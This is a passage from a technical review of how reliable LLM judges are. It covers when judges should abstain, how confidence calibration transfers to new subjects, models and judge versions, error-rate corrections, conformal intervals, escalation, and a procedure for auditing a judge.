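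Much of the damage came from one badly designed rule, which triggered an extra check on claims about what somebody had said. The rule applied the check to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it misclassified "states" as a verb. The other rules corrected four verdicts but made three correct ones wrong. One of them detected a real contradiction when the judge reasoned that a claim about Labor Day was refuted but then wrote "supported". The rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. In all five cases of this kind, following the judge's own ratings of the passages would have given the correct verdict.

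Some abstentions that count as errors are defensible. For example, one passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film. The annotators concluded from this that the film isn't horror, but the judge abstained, which is reasonable because a film can be both.

A larger judge isn't necessarily better at deciding when to abstain. In the study with fixed evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues gave 300 AVeriTeC claims to two Qwen judges. The 9-billion-parameter judge labelled 186 correctly and the 27-billion-parameter judge 156. The larger judge did worse mainly because it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one. It gave 22 fewer wrong definite verdicts, but also 35 fewer right ones. A team that loses more from a wrong verdict than from a withheld one might still prefer the larger judge.

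*Commit or Abstain?* reports a similar trade-off. When no holding was correct, the decision model Jev still picked one in 30% of items, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Jev also abstained on 26% of the items that had a correct holding, while every generative model did so on fewer than 8%. Over the whole test, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks than Gemini where no holding was correct, and at least 660 more needless abstentions. That could be worthwhile if a wrong pick puts a false citation before a court and an abstention takes a few minutes of a lawyer's time. Users can also make Jev more or less cautious by setting a threshold on its probabilities.

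### Abstaining on unfamiliar answers

An "unsure" option is necessary for novel cases, because without one a judge has to give a verdict even when it can't decide the case. When Xu's panel could choose only "supports", "refutes" or "not enough evidence", it chose one of the first two for 89% of the conflicting claims. Adding a "conflicting" label, with detailed instructions, reduced this to 19%.

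But the option to abstain probably isn't enough. A judge given an unfamiliar proof may have a complete prompt and still be unable to tell whether the proof works. Judges already give too many verdicts when they have related text but not enough evidence, so they may be even less likely to abstain when they lack the knowledge to judge an answer. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments offered an "unsure" option on correct answers in an unusual form.

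More caution could also make a judge worse at handling unfamiliar answers. If it treats anything unfamiliar as unclear, it will withhold credit from correct but original answers while still passing conventional wrong ones. If the evaluator then drops the cases without a verdict from the results, the judge's measured accuracy may rise.

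## Does a calibration made on old cases hold for new ones?

An evaluator can recalibrate an overconfident judge by labeling some cases and fitting a formula that turns the judge's numbers into better probabilities. The formula usually helps on further cases of the same kind, but on a new subject or a new answering model it can make the probabilities worse. To know whether the formula still helps, the evaluator needs labels for some of the new cases or an assumption about how they differ from the old ones.

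### Two formulas for correcting confidence

Both common formulas first convert the judge's score s, a number between 0 and 1, into log-odds:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

After adjusting the log-odds, they convert the result back into a probability with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T:

corrected score = σ(logit(s) / T)

Platt scaling multiplies them by a and adds b:

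corrected score = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

The evaluator chooses T, or a and b, to fit the corrected scores to the labelled cases as closely as possible. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75.

| Judge's score | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 0.5 and b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Temperature scaling can move scores towards or away from 0.5, but never across it. Platt scaling can also shift all the scores up or down, which helps when a judge is too generous overall. But the size of that shift, b, partly reflects the share of old answers that were correct, which may be very different on new cases.

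Neither formula changes the order of the answers, as long as a is above zero. The AUROC therefore stays the same, because it measures only how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. It doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. A judge that gives every correct answer 0.3 and every incorrect answer 0.2 ranks them perfectly, but its probability for the correct answers is 70 percentage points too low.

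Some corrections use more than the judge's score. In *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026) train regression models on the judge's score and written rationale to bring its scores closer to human ones within a given domain. Such a correction also has to be checked again when the domain changes.

### What happened when judges changed subject

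Afrin and Shihab measured how well these formulas carry over to a new subject. They used 40 questions in each of eight domains, with answers written by a small model. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, and returned a number from 0 to 1. They treated this number as a probability, but they had asked the judge to rate how correct the answer was, so it could have been giving partial credit. This may be one reason the raw numbers were so poor.

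For each judge, the researchers fitted a formula on 24 labelled items from one domain and tested it on 24 items from another. Eight domains give 56 ordered pairs, so eight small open judges gave 448 of these transfers, the primary ones shown in the table. Further transfers came from four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters (224), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (56), and a repeat of the main experiment with a second answering model (448), for a total of 1,176.

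| Correction | Average Brier score in the new domain | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | |
| Platt, fitted on the old domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted on the old domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted on all seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt, fitted on 16 labels from the new domain | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 labels from the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

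Platt scaling fitted on the old domain made 34% of transfers worse, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 new labels made 9% worse. Afrin and Shihab emphasise this contrast, but the two methods differ in both the formula and the labels. Switching from Platt to temperature scaling with the old labels already cuts the share from 34% to 13%. The new labels then reduce it only to 9%, a difference well within the margin of error. New labels made a clearer difference to Platt scaling, where the share fell from 34% to 12%.

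Giving every answer a probability of 0.5 would produce a Brier score of 0.25 in every domain, and the best correction in the table is only slightly better, at 0.243. So most of the benefit for these small judges came from making their probabilities less extreme, which temperature scaling can do wherever the labels come from. The judges' AUROC averaged only 0.61, so their outputs contained little information about correctness for any correction to use.

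The case for new labels is stronger for better judges. The four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average raw Brier score of 0.299 (lower is better). Platt scaling fitted on the old domain made 55% of their transfers worse and raised the average by 0.018, while calibrating with 16 new labels lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232. The old-domain scaling raised it by 0.052, while the version with new labels lowered it by 0.052 and made no transfer worse. A crude correction probably helps a better judge less and can harm it more, but this evidence comes from five judges, only one of which was a frontier model.

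Better probabilities did not always lead to better decisions either. When Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer with a score of at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the total penalty under a rule they had fixed in advance.

The results are also limited by the small test sets. With only 24 items per transfer, some transfers will look better or worse by chance. The answering models were small too, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In two of the eight domains, the correctness labels came partly from word overlap and partly from another small model. The study therefore shows fairly well how these methods compare on average, but not how much harm to expect from a particular judge on a particular subject.

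### Can the share of correct answers warn of a failure?

The "accuracy gap", the difference between the two domains in the share of candidate answers that are correct, was a weak predictor of trouble. (Afrin and Shihab call this share accuracy, but it describes the answering model, not the judge.) The gap's correlation with how much Platt scaling changed the Brier score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and only 0.09 with the second answering model. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 labelled new cases was more useful, and predicted the corrected score with both answering models.

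The calibration error is at least the gap between the average corrected score and the share of correct answers. If the corrected scores average 0.8 and only 60% of the answers are correct, the error is at least 0.2. But closing this gap doesn't guarantee a small error, as Afrin and Shihab prove.

Suppose a judge gives half the answers a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. The table shows how many answers are correct at each score in the old domain and in two possible new ones.

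| | Old domain | New domain A | New domain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct among answers scored 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Correct among answers scored 0.75 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Correct overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The scores have the same distribution in all three domains, and the accuracy gap is zero in both new ones. But the judge is perfectly calibrated in domain A and wrong by 0.5 at every score in domain B. Real judges' scores will seldom be exactly reversed, but a milder change can also go unnoticed. If half the answers were correct at each score, the gap would still be zero, but the calibration error would be 0.25.

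Their other proof concerns evaluators who have many new cases but no labels for them. Suppose the judge gives all the new cases the same score and the recalibration method has no other way to tell them apart. In one world a quarter of the answers are correct, and in another three quarters are. The method receives the same data in both worlds, so it must give the same probability q. Its error is |q − 0.25| in the first world and |q − 0.75| in the second. The two errors add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. The safest choice is q = 0.5, which is wrong by 0.25 in both worlds.

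Unlabelled cases may still be useful, but this proof shows that no method can guarantee calibration from them unless the evaluator makes an assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

A team can also use labels to test formally whether a correction has failed, but Afrin and Shihab's test needs many of them. In simulations based on their data, it detected only 13% of harmful transfers with 1,024 labels from each domain, and passing it does not mean that the correction is safe. A team with 16 labels will get more from using them to fit a new correction.

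### Three kinds of shift and their remedies

The usual assumptions correspond to three kinds of shift. Let X be everything the judge reads and Y be whether the candidate answer is correct.

In **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance that a given input contains a correct answer does not. For example, a team checks its judge on mostly short algebra problems and then uses it on mostly long ones. The few long problems in the old set are still a good guide, so the team can give them more weight when fitting the formula. This is importance weighting, and each old case gets the weight

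w(x) = (how common x is among new cases) / (how common x is among old cases)

In **label shift**, the share of correct answers changes, but correct answers still look like the old correct ones and incorrect answers still look like the old incorrect ones. This would happen if the answers came from a weaker model that makes the same sorts of mistakes more often. The remedy is to estimate the new share of correct answers and adjust the judge's probabilities accordingly.

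In **conditional shift**, the same input changes from correct to incorrect or the reverse, which labels collected before the change can't reveal. For example, if a shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, a chatbot's reply that promises a refund after 45 days becomes wrong.

A recalibration formula uses only the judge's score, and the meaning of a score can change when new cases differ from the old ones. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If 80% of a model's answers are correct, 92% of the answers the judge passes will be correct. If only half of the model's answers are correct, that figure falls to 75%, and anyone still relying on the 92% will be overconfident.

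Afrin and Shihab tested the remedies on artificial data built from real judge scores, where they knew which shift had occurred. The table gives average Brier scores.

| Type of shift | Platt scaling from old cases | Remedy, estimated from the data | Remedy, using the true weights or shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate (a strong shift) | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Label | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
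| Conditional | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of domain | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

(The remedy in the last two rows is importance weighting.)

Weighting worked as the theory predicts under the strong covariate shift but did nothing for the real changes of domain, because the old and new questions had too little in common. A simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, so there were no similar old cases to give more weight to, and the weights came out nearly equal. The label-shift remedy did worse on the real changes of domain, making about half the transfers worse than they were with no correction. A change from mathematics to summaries evidently fits neither remedy's assumption, so a team that applies one without checking may do harm.

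### Correcting an average with the judge's error rates

Many evaluators only need an average, such as the share of a new model's answers that are correct. This is an easier problem, because errors on individual answers can cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the judge passes a share

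p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The judge in the example above has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. If it passes 60% of a model's answers, the corrected estimate is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

The correction assumes that q₁ and q₀ are the same for the old and new cases. The share of correct answers can change, so the method handles pure label shift. The basic form of prediction-powered inference, a simpler correction, fails under label shift because it adds the judge's average error on the old cases to its pass rate on the new ones. If 80% of the old answers were correct, this judge passed 78% of all the old answers, so the evaluator adds two points. If a new model is right half the time, the judge passes 60% of its answers, and the corrected estimate is 62% instead of 50%.

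This correction widens the margin of error. Suppose the evaluator estimates the two rates from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, then runs the judge on an unlimited number of new answers. By Lee, Zeng and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% interval around the 50% estimate runs from about 41% to 59%. If people labelled 200 of the new model's answers directly, without the judge, the interval would run from about 43% to 57%. On Chatbot Arena, a set of comparisons in which users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

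A team can still save labels by measuring the error rates once and reusing them for every new answering model. But the rates may differ from model to model, because some mistakes are harder to spot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong when the aim is to compare two models. Write J for q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If both models share the same error rates, the corrected difference between them is

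θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B) / J

For any imperfect judge that is better than guessing, J lies between 0 and 1, so this correction makes the raw difference larger and never changes its sign. If the judge has put the wrong model ahead, the correction increases that model's lead.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge. The questions were of the same kind throughout, and only the answering model was new. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

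| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38 gives a value close to −33.0, so the correction in effect treated the judge as equally good on both models. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful.

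PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference that relies less on the judge when the judge's verdicts carry little information. It did best here because it used labels for each model's own answers, but its interval for biology still did not contain the true lead.

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each answering model before sharing error rates between them. A clear difference, as in biology, is a good reason not to share them, but a small difference isn't enough to make sharing safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the two models were practically tied. The check also needs labels for every model, so sharing saves fewer labels than intended.

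Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest a partial remedy when the error rates depend on something the evaluator can observe, such as answer length. The evaluator measures the rates separately for short and long answers and corrects each group. This can't help if the wrong answers become more or less convincing, because nobody can group answers that way without knowing which are wrong.

### Intervals in place of single scores

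An evaluator can also ask for a range that should contain the human score. Conformal prediction builds this range from the judge's past errors. In the simplest version, the evaluator measures the distance between the judge's score and the human score on each labelled case. For 90% coverage with 99 cases, the evaluator takes the 90th smallest distance, then adds it to and subtracts it from each new score. If that distance is 1.5 on a five-point scale, a judge's score of 3 becomes a range from 1.5 to 4.5.

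The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning they behave as if drawn from the same pool in random order. The error on the new case is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it falls in the first 90 90% of the time. This is true regardless of how good the judge is or what its errors look like, which explains much of the method's appeal. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied it to judges that rate qualities such as coherence and fluency.

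When the judge is bad, the method produces wide ranges. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. With a target of 95%, the ranges contained the human score 99.3% of the time, but they included 4.29 of the five possible scores on average, so a reader would learn almost nothing about the summary from them. With a target of 90%, the ranges still included about three scores.

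Coverage is also an average over all cases. If 5% of answers take an unusual form, the ranges could reach 90% coverage by containing the human score for 95% of the ordinary answers and none of the unusual ones. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the ranges fail on the cases an evaluator is likely to worry about most.

A new answering model or subject can break exchangeability, and then the calibration guarantee no longer holds. *Range-GRPO* (2026) describes how this happens continually when a developer uses a judge's scores to train a model. Each training update changes the model's answers, so the labelled answers become less and less like the ones the judge is scoring.

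Importance weighting can restore the guarantee under covariate shift, but it has the same problem that Afrin and Shihab had with different domains. Nearly every long text is unique, so it is hard to estimate how much more common a given text is among the new cases. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, addresses this with a method called RoWCI, which replaces each text with a short structured description of the features that explain the judge's errors. It then weights the old cases by how well their descriptions match the new ones. Answers on unrelated subjects can have similar descriptions, so old cases can be useful for new ones on different subjects.

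The paper proves that the method recovers the coverage guarantee in terms of these descriptions. In experiments with new answering models, new ways of responding and new topics, its coverage came closer to the target than that of the other methods tested. The method still assumes that the description includes whatever makes the judge err on the new cases, and that the old cases include examples with similar descriptions. If a new model makes a kind of mistake that the description doesn't capture, the ranges will be too narrow, with no sign of the problem. Matching on fewer features makes it easier to find similar old cases but makes such omissions more likely.

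### When the judge is new

A calibration can also fail when the judge changes, even if the cases stay the same. The best recent measurements are in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which 12 judges marked the same 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table shows five older models, each paired with a newer replacement from the same developer.

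| Replacement | Older judge, compared with human marks | Newer judge, compared with human marks | Change | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
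| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

(The changes come from unrounded marks.)

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its students' average would have fallen by 133 points with no change in their writing. The correlation with human marks rose slightly, so a team that chose its judge by correlation would have counted the switch as a small improvement. But another common measure of agreement, which also takes into account how high or low the marks are, fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

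Recalibrating with human marks for 100 essays removed almost all of the 133-point drop on average. A single recalibration would usually come within 13 points of the right level. Individual marks improved much less, because a constant offset doesn't fix disagreements about particular essays. Across the 12 judges, the typical error fell only from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite at first wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by the human marks. After recalibration, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

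All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so a change in the platform's software could account for part of these differences. The human marks are also an imperfect standard, because they came from websites that don't say who marked each essay. This affects the measured gap between each judge and the right mark, but not the gap between two versions.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found much smaller changes. They compared four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model as judges, mostly on choosing between two answers. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points from one release to the next, and none of the nine tests showed a significant difference. The two results are compatible because pairwise judging doesn't reveal a uniform change in strictness. A judge that becomes 100 points stricter on every essay still prefers the same essay in each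 pair. Releases with similar accuracy can also give different verdicts, since they can make mistakes on different pairs.

Whether recalibration works depends on what changed. A formula can correct a shift in the general level of the scores, but a judge that gives nearly everything the same score, like the newer Mistral-Small, is best not used. Zhang and Yang add a third case, in which the order of the items changes. No formula based on the old scores can correct this, because two proposals with the same old score may have different new scores.

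Their Gemma judges are an example of a changed order. The newer version scored weak research proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the older one did, and strong proposals 0.43 higher. These differences partly cancel, so the average moved by only 0.11, too little to reveal them. A correction fitted on strong proposals would have made the scores of weak ones worse.

Some of the reordering after a replacement occurs because even the same version scores proposals inconsistently. Zhang and Yang had each version score all the proposals a second time. Between the two Qwen versions, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, only 12 percentage points more than when one version scored them twice. For Mistral-Small, the figures were 59% and 14 points. For Gemma, they were 39% and 35 points, so the new version caused most of the change there.

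Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge on a few dozen chosen items before it scores anything important. They tried this when GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4. On 48 items, GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, and the check correctly indicated that recalibration was needed. On the larger pool of proposals, the difference was 0.73. The two versions put 33% of those proposals on different sides of the cut-off, and a correction fitted on the 48 items reduced this to 19%.

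## How can an evaluator find the cases a judge should not score alone?

A judge's confident errors on unfamiliar answers matter most, because nothing in its output prompts anyone to check them. Researchers have tested most of the proposed checks on familiar cases or mild changes, so an evaluator has to estimate how well each check would catch these errors partly from how it works.

### Escalating doubtful verdicts

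In selective judging, an evaluator accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold, and passes the other cases to a stronger judge or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with the human majority at a rate chosen in advance.

They start with calibration cases that people have already judged. For each possible threshold, they count the cases that reach it (n) and the disagreements with people among them (d). The observed rate d/n could be low by luck, so they compute an upper limit:

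R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ d) ≥ δ

Here δ is the accepted risk that the procedure fails. Jung and colleagues start from the strictest threshold and lower it until R⁺ exceeds α, the disagreement rate they allow. They then use the last threshold at which R⁺ was no higher than α.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%. If 100 calibration cases have a confidence of at least 0.95 and the judge disagrees with people on five of them, R⁺ is 9.1%, which is below α, so a threshold of 0.95 passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 adds another 100 cases and brings the total to 16 disagreements in 200. The observed rate is 8%, but R⁺ is about 11%, which is above α, so the threshold stays at 0.95.

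The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for almost any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves few verdicts above the threshold. Jung and colleagues therefore show the judge five examples of a person's past choices, ask it to predict that person's verdict, and average the probabilities over five such people. On one set of chat comparisons, this cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error to 9.5 points, from 21.7 with token probabilities. Replacing the people's choices with random ones still cut it to 11.3, so most of the gain came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating real people.

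One method saves money by asking Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4-turbo, moving on only when the current judge isn't confident enough. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the three judges together gave verdicts on 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the target in only 0.1% of splits.

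The proof assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues examined what happens when this assumption fails by calibrating on answers from one group of models and testing on answers from another.

| Target agreement | Average agreement reached | Cases given a verdict | Splits meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
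| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

This is encouraging for teams that only change the answering model. But both groups of models came from the same collection and the questions were of the same kind, so the result can't be extended to a new subject, or to correct answers in a form the judge misreads.

The method is good at finding cases that divide people. Human annotators agreed with one another less on the cases where it withheld a verdict (82%, compared with 90% on the others). But a confident error on an unfamiliar answer passes the threshold like any other confident verdict, and if the cheapest judge makes it, the case never reaches the stronger ones. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a later method that limits the rate of wrong verdicts, makes the same assumption about new cases.

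### Reading uncertainty from inside the judge

A judge's internal state might contain signs of doubt that its written confidence leaves out. Radharapu and colleagues look for them with a linear probe, a formula that takes the numbers h in a middle layer of the model at the last token and computes

confidence = w · h + b

cut off at 0 and 1. They fit w and b by minimising the Brier score for whether the judge's verdict was right. The training data were 4,000 comparisons, half with checkable answers and half with human preferences. The judge itself stays the same, and the probe needs only one run.

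On other checkable questions from the same source, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's calibration error was 13.1 points with written confidence and 2.5 with the probe. The table shows results for four judges on two benchmarks that were not in the probe's training data. Each pair gives the result for written confidence first, then the result for the probe.

| Judge | Calibration error, JudgeBench | Calibration error, RewardBench | AUROC, JudgeBench |
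|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 14.5 → 7.7 | 4.5 → 6.7 | 58% → 58% |
| Qwen 32B | 10.7 → 5.9 | 2.7 → 10.6 | 69% → 71% |
| J1 Llama 8B | 26.3 → 13.5 | 0.7 → 19.0 | 54% → 55% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7 → 12.6 | 1.9 → 19.2 | 64% → 62% |

For seven of the eight judges tested on JudgeBench, the probe also had a lower calibration error than the majority vote of ten runs. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that probes generalise well to new benchmarks and that their confidence estimates are merely cautious on easy ones like RewardBench.

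The probes may instead have learned roughly how often a judge is right on the training data, and kept their confidence near that level. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 58% to 79% across the training sets, and was 67% on JudgeBench and 86% on RewardBench. A probe that gave every verdict a confidence of about 67% would look well calibrated on JudgeBench and underconfident on RewardBench. The real probes vary their confidence somewhat, but a tendency to stay near the training accuracy would explain much of the pattern.

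The AUROC column matters more for finding errors because it measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The probe does this little better than written confidence, although its confidence is closer to the judge's average accuracy on JudgeBench. A probe also needs access to the model's internal states, which rules out most commercial judges, and it may need retraining whenever the judge changes.

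### Asking several judges

If judges made unrelated mistakes, they would rarely all be wrong together, and any disagreement would be a useful warning. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

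Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors coincide with φ, the average correlation between pairs of judges in which items they get wrong. The number of independent judges that k correlated ones are worth is then

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. If φ stays the same, adding more judges can't raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority verdict was right on 72% of 1,000 items, no better than the best single judge. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%.

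Disagreement still caught most of the errors. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, so they were unanimously wrong on 29. The majority was wrong on about 280 items in all. A team that sent every item with any disagreement to a person would therefore have caught about 250 of the 280 errors, but it would have had to review 681 of the 1,000 items. (Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people, so both numbers would probably be lower in ordinary use.)

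The remaining 29 are confident errors, and they occurred on ordinary items. Unfamiliar answers could produce a larger share of confident errors, because models trained on similar data may lack the same knowledge or read a vague rule the same way. For example, an evaluator who relied on the LLM judges' agreement would have missed the dispute over the Thai bar-exam essays, and Xu's panel gave confident verdicts on mixed evidence.

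Choosing more varied judges helps only a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. A person who knows the subject is more likely to add independent information than another model.

### Adding noise to the input

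A judge that really uses its input should get worse as the input becomes more corrupted. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, turn this into a test that a judge should pass before anyone relies on it. They add increasing amounts of noise, measure performance five times at each level, and fit a straight line:

performance = β₀ + β₁ × noise + random error

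The judge passes if β₁ is significantly below zero. The noise consists of missing words, swapped letters and typing errors in text, and random amounts added to the numbers in tables.

GPT-5-mini passed on all four text datasets, but on only 49 of 138 classification tasks with tables and 5 of 21 tasks that required predicting a number. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the model may have relied on shortcuts or memorised associations where noise made no difference. In support, they report that its median accuracy on clean data was 62% on those tasks and 69% on the others, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to +19 points. Low accuracy could also explain why noise made no difference, since a model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.

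The test is a poor way to find confident errors on unfamiliar answers. It gives one result for a whole task and doesn't pick out individual cases. GPT-5-mini was also labelling data, such as the sentiment of film reviews, not marking another model's answers. A judge could easily do worse on proofs full of typing errors and still reject a valid proof that uses an unexpected method. The test also needs correct labels, and an evaluator who has them for new cases can check the judge's accuracy directly.

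### Measuring how unfamiliar a case is

More directly, an evaluator can ignore the judge's confidence and measure how far a new case is from the known ones. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for decision models, on tasks such as choosing the topic of a news story. It converts each input into an embedding and measures its distance to the nearest inputs in a reference set. An input farther away than 95% of the reference inputs counts as unknown, and the model must then be more certain before it may answer.

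An input's distance from familiar inputs was a poor predictor of error. Saeed and colleagues left distance out of their risk score because some unfamiliar inputs were easy and some familiar-looking knowledge questions got confident wrong answers. They used it only to choose between thresholds, which made little difference. A score trained to predict errors from several signs of uncertainty helped more. With a 10% limit on the error rate, thresholds on this score led to error rates above the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 for thresholds on the probability of the chosen option.

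Another of their checks tracks the mix of the model's answers. In windows of 50 cases, it detected 95% to 99% of the changes in how often each option was correct, which the checks based on confidence and distance missed. Similarly, a team could monitor how often its judge passes answers. A jump in the pass rate from 70% to 90% is worth investigating, though the answering model may have improved.

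These experiments used small models and did not involve judging answers. If a judge were calibrated on algebra, distance would probably flag an answer about contract law but not a subtly wrong proof. Distance is therefore more useful for choosing which answers people should sample than for identifying wrong verdicts. Saeed and colleagues say they can't give a guarantee for kinds of change they haven't seen, which agrees with Afrin and Shihab's proof that unlabelled cases alone can't guarantee calibration.

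### A procedure for auditing a judge

Every automatic signal can miss a confident error, so an evaluator also needs people to score some answers that no signal has flagged. The following procedure combines a sample of those answers with the automatic checks.

The team first builds a fixed set of answers that people have scored, perhaps a few dozen to a few hundred. It records the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings with every verdict. It reruns the judge on the fixed set whenever any of these changes, and should also do so at regular intervals in case a provider changes the model without notice. Like the fixed items in Li's *Who Drifted*, this set reveals changes in the judge but not problems with scoring new kinds of answer.

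New kinds of answers need their own sample. The team groups incoming answers by observable features such as the answering model, subject, language, format, or distance from the fixed set. When a new group appears, people score some of its answers before seeing the judge's verdicts. Jung and colleagues' upper limit gives a rough idea of how many answers they need to score. If the judge agrees with people on all 22 answers in a sample, the team can be 90% confident that its error rate in that group is below 10%. With one disagreement, the team needs 38 answers to reach the same confidence. Temperature scaling with 16 new labels may improve the judge's confidence scores, but 16 labels are too few to show with 90% confidence that its error rate is below 10%.

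Some new kinds of answer won't match any group the team thought of, so the team also needs a purely random sample that includes high-confidence verdicts. If a kind makes up 5% of answers, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. For the same chance with a kind that makes up 1%, the sample has to be about 300. The people scoring must also recognise the example as unusual, so it helps to ask them to note any answer whose method or form they haven't seen before.

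Finally, the team sends flagged cases to people, including verdicts below the confidence threshold, disagreements between judges, and every answer from a group that hasn't passed its own check. Identified-first evaluation can reveal cases where the rubric doesn't determine a winner. The person reviewing such a case needs the authority to add a premise and record it. The team then adds the human scores for new kinds of answer to the calibration data and keeps an unchanged copy of the fixed set for comparison.

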